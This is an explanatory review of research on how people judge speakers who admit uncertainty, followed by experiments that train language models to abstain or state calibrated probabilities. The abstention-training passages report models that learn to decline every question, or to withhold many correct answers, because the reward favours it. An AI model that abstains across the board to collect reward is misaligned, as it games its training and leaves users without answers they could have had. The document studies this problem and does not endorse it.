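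In a follow-up published in 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. Participants seemed to care whether a witness's confidence had been justified. The ability to judge this may develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged 5 and 6 used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults found speakers less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

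The witnesses were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by believing the wrong one. In the first experiment in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), however, better guesses improved participants' chance of winning $100. The 184 participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each guess, a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph suggested a ten-pound range, and the participant could revise the guess. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. Some gave the right range for five photographs in a row, and others missed by two to four ranges every time.

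Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Confidence then helped only the advisers who were right. On a five-point scale of credibility, accurate advisers scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure. Inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how close each piece of advice had been. One group learned this for free, another never learned it, and a third could buy the information with lottery tickets for the prize. In the table, "influence" is how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 100% means adopting it fully.

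| Feedback on the adviser | Measure | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, adviser always right | Credibility | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free, adviser always wrong | Credibility | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| None | Credibility | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| None | Influence | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | Influence | 77% | 54% |

It makes sense that participants harshly rated advisers who were confident and wrong. An honest adviser who is 30% sure each time has about a 17% chance of being wrong five times in a row. For an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the chance is about three in ten million. Participants were more forgiving of underconfidence. The accurate but unsure advisers were clearly underconfident, since an adviser who is right only 30% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of being right five times in a row. When feedback was free, they still scored almost as well as the accurate advisers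 who sounded sure.

Without feedback, confident advisers had much more influence than unsure ones, whether they were right or wrong. Offering feedback for sale did not solve this, because only 44% of participants ever bought any. Having a confident adviser made participants less likely to buy feedback (35% did, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser), and so less likely to discover that the confidence was unjustified. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had an influence of 83% and unsure ones 42%. Among buyers, the figures were 67% and 68%. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers may have differed in other ways, such as being more sceptical from the start.

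Some listeners are less impressed by confidence than others, though researchers disagree about which. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a stronger "need for cognition", roughly a liking for effortful thought, were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Enjoying thought and reflecting before answering may be different traits. Palmeira and Heath also found that reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain, which suggests that reflective thinkers compared the adviser's confidence with how predictable the situation was.

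### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser can warn a listener that a prediction may be wrong by expressing doubt ("I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win") or by giving a probability ("There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). Earlier research on confident advisers mostly did not separate the two, but *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) did so in 11 studies with 4,806 people.

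In six of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser and was based on betting markets, so it was good advice regardless of wording. Participants then rated the advice and the adviser. The table compares several wordings with an unqualified prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win the game", using results quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

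| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but..." | Lower |
| "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that..." | About the same |
| A range of points | No lower |
| "are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that..." | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that..." | Higher |

People also preferred uncertain advice when choosing between two advisers. When the first adviser gave a definite prediction and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, 16.2% chose the second. In a laboratory study, the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher, so an adviser who can honestly say "90%" gains more from stating a probability than one who has to say "52%".

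One possible explanation is that a probability attributes the uncertainty to the game, while "I am not sure" attributes it to the adviser. Someone who knew everything about both teams might still put the chance at 57%. Backus and Little's model makes a similar distinction between a question that nobody could answer and one that a better expert would have answered. Sports fans already know that games are unpredictable, so they don't need a separate check to tell that a flat prediction claims too much. The explanation fits "probably" less well, since that word also describes the game. Perhaps "probably" counts against an adviser because it expresses uncertainty without indicating how much.

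In two exploratory studies that collected over 10,000 responses, members of the public described high confidence as good and overconfidence as bad. They made little distinction between low confidence and underconfidence, and viewed both negatively. This suggests that people may judge a speaker poorly for being unsure, even when the speaker has good reason to be.

*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* was written by someone who prepares population projections for local councils and had expected Gaertig and Simmons to find the opposite, because planners usually ask for a single number. Both observations may be true, since a planner can respect a forecaster who gives a range and still want one figure to put in the plan, particularly if elected councillors have to approve it.

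Every adviser in these studies gave some kind of prediction, so the studies do not show that people tolerate "I don't know". An adviser who says "57%" tells the listener which team to bet on, but one who says only "I don't know" describes their own state, as in the unpopular "I am not sure", without giving a prediction. On this evidence, an adviser with any useful estimate should state it as a probability or a range. The best evidence on how listeners judge people who have no estimate comes from medicine.

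### Official figures with a margin of error

Statisticians and journalists often leave out margins of error for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people without work. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows ratings averaged over all three topics, with higher numbers meaning more uncertainty or more trust.

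| Rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number, though the drop could have been chance, while a verbal warning lowered it a lot. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, trust in the number fell by 0.15 standard deviations with a range and 0.55 with a verbal warning. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with a verbal warning.

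Readers who learn that a number is uncertain ought to trust the number somewhat less, and doing so is neither a mistake nor a penalty for honesty. Losing trust in the source is what harms the speaker, and a range caused almost no such loss. The verbal warning probably did worse because it left readers to imagine how wrong the number might be. Readers who got the warning judged the number far more uncertain than those who saw the range.

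In the second experiment, however, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and changed the verbal warning to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Neither change detectably affected how uncertain the number seemed. Readers noticed the margin of error but not its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A range is more informative than a vague warning only if readers can judge how wide it is.

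The fourth experiment used figures on migration to Britain, a topic that divides the public more than unemployment does. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less, but they reacted to the added uncertainty no differently from other people. Again, only the explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figures, and no wording lowered trust in the civil servants.

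The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. An article on the British labour market gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". In a short survey answered by 1,531 readers, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians behind it was not detectably lower. The result is reassuring for an established statistical office that publishes a narrow range, but it may not hold for an unknown consultant who gives a wide one.

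### Scientists who admit limits

Admitting uncertainty can also affect what people think of the speaker's character. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,034 people on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong.

In one study, 317 people read about a fictional scientist, Susan Moore, who was developing treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the assertive version, the colleague said she was not afraid to assert what she knew. The neutral version included no such remarks. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 6.43 for the humble scientist, 6.17 for the neutral one and 5.62 for the assertive one. The difference between humble and neutral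 could have been due to chance, so the evidence that arrogance reduces trust is stronger than the evidence that humility increases it.

In a third study, about a psychologist who researched political conversations, readers did trust the humble version more than the neutral one (6.46 compared with 5.98). In the fourth, 36% of those who read about a humble climate scientist asked for information on switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of those who read about an arrogant one. That study had no neutral version, so the gap may again come mainly from a dislike of arrogance. Koetke and colleagues found no sign that the scientist's gender or race changed these effects.

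In all three studies, a third party described the scientist as humble. The fifth study tested what happens when scientists express humility themselves, as they usually have to do to benefit from it. A sample of 679 people, matched to the US census, read an interview with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. The scientist expressed personal humility (for example, by being willing to change her mind and share credit), described the limits of her methods, described the limits of her results, or did none of these.

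| What the scientist expressed | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about limits | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust were too small to be statistically reliable, and trust was already so high that it had little room to rise. Belief in the research fell when the scientist described specific limits. Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, which it is for a scientist who wants people to act on her findings, but a reader who hears about a real weakness in a study has good reason to believe it less. The experiment did not measure how much belief the research deserved, so it can't show whether the better-informed readers had become too sceptical or had been too trusting before.

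*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post by a social psychologist about a separate study, reports that climate scientists gained credibility by expressing some uncertainty about their predictions, but that the effect had limits.

### Doctors who admit not knowing

Many doctors worry that admitting doubt will alarm their patients. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in several ways in one video and did not mention it in the other.

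After watching both videos, 71 of the 111 participants (64%) preferred the doctor who expressed uncertainty. They had also rated each video separately on scales from 0 to 10. The uncertain doctor left them 1.14 points more worried. They rated that doctor 0.35 points higher for competence and 0.17 points higher for trust, but both differences could have been due to chance. A large loss of trust is unlikely, since the 99% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.30 points to a gain of 0.65.

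Some doctors express uncertainty so that patients will come back if their symptoms persist. The video study supports this only weakly, because the 0.31-point rise in participants' stated likelihood of seeking further help was not statistically reliable. Seeing both videos may also have made the confident doctor look evasive, whereas a real patient usually meets one doctor and can't tell what that doctor has left out. The participants were also mostly over 50, mostly graduates, and not ill with the condition in the video.

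Other studies are less favourable. Cox and colleagues cite research in paediatrics in which explicit uncertainty went with lower perceived competence and less trust. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a Swiss project in which researchers surveyed 120 people imagining themselves as patients and recorded 36 general practitioners with 69 of their patients. They counted direct statements such as "I don't know" together with milder words such as "maybe" and "might". Expressed uncertainty went with lower satisfaction only among male patients with female doctors. An effect confined to one combination of doctor and patient in samples this small may be chance, but it suggests that patients may react worse to the same words from some doctors than from others.

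*Saying "I Don't Know"*, a study of videos of fertility consultations, found that doctors used the phrase often, mostly when discussing treatment, costs and timing. Patients took the point up immediately in a quarter of cases, and the researchers describe their reactions as positive. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same patients would have reacted to a confident guess.

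These results are compatible if the setting matters. A doctor who expresses doubt in a full consultation also examines the patient, lists the possibilities and says what to do next. This gives the patient other evidence of the doctor's competence, which someone reading a single line of advice lacks.

### Changing the listener instead of the speaker

If listeners penalise experts for admitting limits, one could try to change listeners' attitudes. Keating and Walker's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, published by emlyon, summarises five years of research on what people think an expert is. Most respondents defined expertise by exceptional knowledge, and many also mentioned results or specialist education, but few mentioned intellectual humility.

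Keating and Walker then ran two online experiments with managers. Each manager watched one of three short videos. One praised humble experts, another praised highly confident experts, and the third, for comparison, was about negotiation styles. In the first experiment, the managers then imagined working with someone in an expert role who was open about their limitations. In the second, they imagined recruiting such a person. In both, managers who had watched the video about humility rated the person as more of an expert than the other managers did.

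This suggests that experts who admit the limits of their knowledge lose standing partly because of what listeners believe an expert should be like, and that a few minutes of explanation can change that belief. An organisation might find it easier to tell its managers what to value than to persuade each of its experts to risk looking ignorant.

But the managers gave their ratings shortly after a video had told them which answer was admirable, and some may have just followed the hint. They were also judging an imaginary colleague and faced no consequences for a bad choice. A manager with a deadline and an impatient client might react differently to a real expert who says "I don't know". Keating and Walker want to find out whether the change can last for weeks or years, and whether it helps people notice when an expert speaks outside their field.

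That last question is the most important, because incompetent people can admit limits too. If a video leads managers to give a higher rating to everyone who admits limits, it has made them more generous without helping them judge competence. Training people or AI systems to say "I don't know" can fail in a similar way, if they answer less often but get no better at choosing what to answer. A stronger test would show managers several experts who admit limits, only some of whom know their subject, and measure whether the video helps managers tell them apart.

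### Machines that express doubt

A company may lose customers if its chatbot admits doubt, but users need to know which answers to check. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues published an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its replies included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that their accuracy improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

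Gaertig and Simmons found that the same phrase lowers people's opinion of a human adviser. When the search engine used it, the loss of trust helped the listener. That loss of trust also complements Ma and colleagues' training of people's self-confidence, which did not reduce over-reliance.

A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In experiments published by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

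Showing a model's probabilities can also help. In an online experiment, people identified plants and animals using recommendations from an image-recognition model, which made them more accurate and more confident. Participants who also saw the probability the model gave each possible label were more accurate still, but no more confident. Those who knew more about the subject became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers considered appropriate. Besides warning users to be careful, as a single hedge does, a list of probabilities shows which alternative to consider, and someone who can tell two similar species apart can use that information.

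People don't always rely less on a machine that expresses uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 people for *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, and in ten of them the adviser was a statistical model. Participants first made their own prediction, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw the model's best guess, for example 45 points, either alone or with a statement that the total had a 75% chance of being between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own figure or the model's, and they earned money for accuracy.

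People followed the advice slightly more often when it came with a range, choosing it for about 3 percentage points more of their predictions on average. They did so in nine of the ten sports studies, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Since the advice was usually better than the participants' own guesses, this small change usually helped them.

Giving a range with advice could also hurt listeners. Some participants received random advice that was less accurate than their own guesses. The effect of the range did not depend on whether the advice was good or random, or on whether people had seen the adviser's earlier predictions alongside the results. A range seems to make advice look more credible in general, but it gives listeners useful information only if its source is well calibrated.

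How uncertainty is worded matters for machines much as it does for people. Saying "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the search engine, while giving a range of figures increased their reliance on the statistical model. A developer who wanted to seem candid without losing users could choose the range, but this would make users safer only if the figures were accurate.

### When an admission is expensive

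How listeners judge a speaker who admits uncertainty depends first on the wording. Giving a probability or range usually does little harm to the speaker's standing and sometimes improves it, whereas saying "I am not sure" tends to lower it. A bare "I don't know" is probably riskier still, because it gives the listener no estimate, but researchers have rarely compared it directly with a range from the same speaker.

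People lose less credibility for admitting uncertainty if they have a good record. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, unsure advisers whom participants knew to be accurate were rated only 0.14 points less credible than confident ones. The BBC's readers likewise had reasons to trust official statisticians before they saw a margin of error. A new employee has no such record, and must either show competence in another way or accept a larger loss of credibility than an established colleague would suffer.

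Whether listeners can check the answers matters most. The unsure adviser had about a third less influence than the confident one when participants could not learn who was right, but the confident adviser's errors were more damaging when they could. Listeners still have to get that information, and they are least inclined to look for it when the speaker sounds certain. An employer who wants honest admissions of ignorance should therefore check confident answers routinely, not only when someone becomes suspicious.

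## Experiments that train language models to abstain

The developer of a language model can decide exactly how the model is rewarded for saying "I don't know", while an expert who says it depends on how the listener reacts. Since 2023, researchers have used this control mainly by training models on examples that express doubt, scoring abstentions separately from errors, and rewarding models for stating accurate probabilities. Most of these experiments reduced wrong answers, but it is harder to tell whether the models became better at choosing which answers to withhold, because the training often improved the answers too.

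### Labelling questions by what the model already knows

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of questions and correct answers. If the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, this can teach it to guess, giving a definite answer whether or not it has the information.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) adapted the training examples to the model's existing knowledge. They asked the model every question in the training set, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer for each question it got right and "I am unsure" to the correct answer for each question it got wrong. They fine-tuned the model on these examples. The resulting model gives an answer with one of the two phrases, and a developer can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

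The researchers tested three open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured average precision, which reaches 100% if a model is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. The table shows the largest model's results on ParaRel (factual questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects).

| Test | Subjects | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
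|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same as in training | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| ParaRel | New | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| MMLU | Same as in training | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| MMLU | New | 77.4% | 67.4% |

For the two smaller models, the methods scored within about 3.5 points of each other, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes did better. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure discrimination alone.

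Asking each question once is a crude test of knowledge, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as knowing the answer. In a variant, the researchers asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as "unsure". This usually worked slightly better. But both versions fix the labels before training, so the labels may become outdated if the model learns or forgets facts during training.

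### One update with a three-way reward

Reinforcement learning scores the replies the model gives during training instead of using fixed labels. In a common method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several replies to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then makes replies with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

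Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, and two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table compares two ways of rewarding these replies. The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

| Reply | Number | Three-way reward | Minus the average | Two-way reward | Minus the average |
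|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.375 | 1 | +0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the three-way reward, the average is −0.375, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more probable. With the two-way reward, the average is 0.25, and the update penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error.

The three-way reward doesn't favour abstention on every question. If five of the eight replies were right and two were wrong, the average reward would be 0.375, higher than the 0 for abstaining. Abstaining scores above average only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a one-point error penalty. If abstaining earns *r* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *r*) / 2.

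If none of the eight replies abstains, the update has no abstention to reinforce, and a harsher penalty doesn't help. Terven and colleagues point out that under their scoring, a higher threshold lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount. Subtracting the average reward then cancels the change. Training can also get stuck when all eight replies are "I don't know", because they all earn the same reward and the model gets no signal that it could have answered.

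### Fewer errors for few lost answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the three-way reward to train two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on CRAG's test questions. The abstentions and selective risk were calculated from the published rates. In some runs the model also received retrieved documents, which could contain the answer.

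| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| No | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60% |
| No | Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57% |
| No | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Yes | Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

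Without documents, the three-way reward reduced coverage from 85% to 55%. Withholding that many answers at random would have removed about 14 right answers per 100 questions, but the trained model lost only 1.4. This comparison slightly overstates how well the model chose which answers to withhold, because training also improved its answers. The benefit is still large compared with the model trained on the two-way reward, which had the same practice and answered every question. The three-way model gave about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than that model and 41 fewer wrong ones.

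On difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some others were wrong nearly every time. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse than the simple reward. They suspect the labels became outdated as the model learned, a problem that R-Tuning shares.

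The model lost more right answers when every abstention earned a positive reward. With documents available, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 led the model to abstain on 8.6 more questions per 100 and give only 1.1 fewer right answers. Raising the reward again, to 0.5, added 9.7 abstentions but reduced right answers by 6.1.

### When models abstain too much or never start

Experiments with smaller models show how easily the reward can go wrong. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and the reward for abstaining varied. The table adds the confidence threshold that each reward implies.

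| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options was worth just as much, so neither model had a reason to abstain. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. This was close to the best it could do, because it had been right only about half the time. Always abstaining earned it 0.30 points per question, while the more selective behaviour it had learned at a reward of 0 would have earned about 0.32. A reward that suits one model can therefore lead a weaker one to stop answering.

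Qwen kept answering after training, but its caution also led it to withhold many right answers. Before training, it got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the option to abstain. At a reward of 0.3, both figures fell by about 17 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

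Jha and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning, it never abstained, although its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

To get the model to start abstaining, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. In another version, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. After reinforcement learning, the first version was right on 35% of problems and wrong on 26%, and the second was right on 21% and wrong on 34%. Both abstained on about four problems in ten, but their selective risk was 43% and 61%, compared with 34% for the model that never abstained. Training the model to say "I don't know"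 harmed its mathematics more than it helped it avoid mistakes. Jha and colleagues attribute the second version's poor result to its fine-tuning examples, which left the model saying "I don't know" about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse mathematically how training can lead a model to abstain on every question. Their theorem concerns models that lose points on average at the start of training, which can immediately improve their score by always abstaining. They argue that this can also disable a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Two methods published in 2026, UCPO and TIAR, try to prevent constant abstention by adjusting the credit for abstaining during training instead of fixing it in advance.

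### Rewarding a stated probability

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right, which leaves the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and *q* is the stated probability. A right answer given at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49.

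The reward's first term keeps the model from giving deliberately wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence, which would make its stated probability perfect. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected reward is *p*². An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0. The first term doesn't prevent deliberate errors under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because that score's penalty has no limit. An honest report of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

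The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia. In the table, "pairs ranked correctly" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 50% is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

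| Training | Test | Right | Pairs ranked correctly | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 54% | 53 |
| Reward for right answers | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 50% | 37 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 66% | 7 |
| Reward with Brier score | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 69% | 3 |
| None | Six others | 53.3% | 54% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers | Six others | 53.9% | 50% | 46 |
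| The same, with a separate confidence model | Six others | 53.9% | 58% | 24 |
| Reward with Brier score | Six others | 56.2% | 68% | 21 |

The Brier term improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Most calibration training achieves less with people. It tends to lower their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But the model started with almost no discrimination, so it had more room to improve. Some of its improvement on HotpotQA may also come from detecting that a paragraph was missing, which is easier than detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

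Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than instructions did. The model trained only for right answers had a calibration error of 37 points on HotpotQA, which fell to 34 when Damani and colleagues told it to reason about its uncertainty. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even without this reasoning.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10 and left accuracy unchanged at about 73%. A separate confidence model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, ranking 78% of pairs correctly compared with 67% for the model trained with the Brier term. That model could match the 78% if it was first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but its accuracy in other subjects was then 44%, down from 48% before any training.

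### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions have no answer, whatever data a model was trained on. For example, a problem may require the value of *x*² + *y* but include no information about *y*. The best response is to point out that *y* is undefined.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" when a problem is unanswerable. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, roughly 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1.

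Unlike the three-way reward, the last rule scores abstaining below a wrong answer whenever the question has an answer. A model that followed it perfectly would still guess a stranger's birthday. The training therefore teaches the model to spot faulty questions but not to abstain on sound ones it can't answer.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: correct explanation | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained |
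|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Before training, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The full training raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%, while abstention on answerable ones barely changed. A general increase in caution would have raised both. When trained without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have tried to answer.

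However, much of the improvement didn't require training. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. Training on unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones, though a comparison with the original model doesn't show this. The version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. On two sets of questions unlike the training questions, abstention on the unanswerable ones rose by only 9 and 10 points.

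Zhang, Diao and colleagues had reported even higher figures for models trained with R-Tuning, which declined 87 to 99% of unanswerable questions. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Training a separate judge of answers

All these methods change the model that answers. A developer can instead leave that model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters.

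To build the selector, the researchers had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They then trained a modified copy of the model to predict which of these 8,000 answers were right, and used another 500 questions to convert the copy's scores into calibrated probabilities. The system showed an answer only if its probability of being right exceeded the threshold and otherwise replied "I don't know". For comparison, the researchers built a simple filter by asking the original model whether each of its answers was true and calibrating its responses on the same 500 questions.

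They also trained the answering model with four versions of reinforcement learning, running each from three random starts. Version A compared replies in groups of four, and the others used groups of eight. Versions A and B practised each question at one threshold, while C and D practised it at three. In version D, the prompt stated the different thresholds, but the reward always used 75%.

The researchers tested every system at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. They used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from a different source, Natural Questions. The score is the average points per question under their scoring rule, so a system that always abstains gets zero.

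| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Version A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Version B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Version C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
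| Version D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Simple filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Greater caution can't produce both changes, so the selector must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but selective risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the simple filter. Nearly all the gain in coverage came from the 85% threshold, where the simple filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and was wrong on 11.3% of those.

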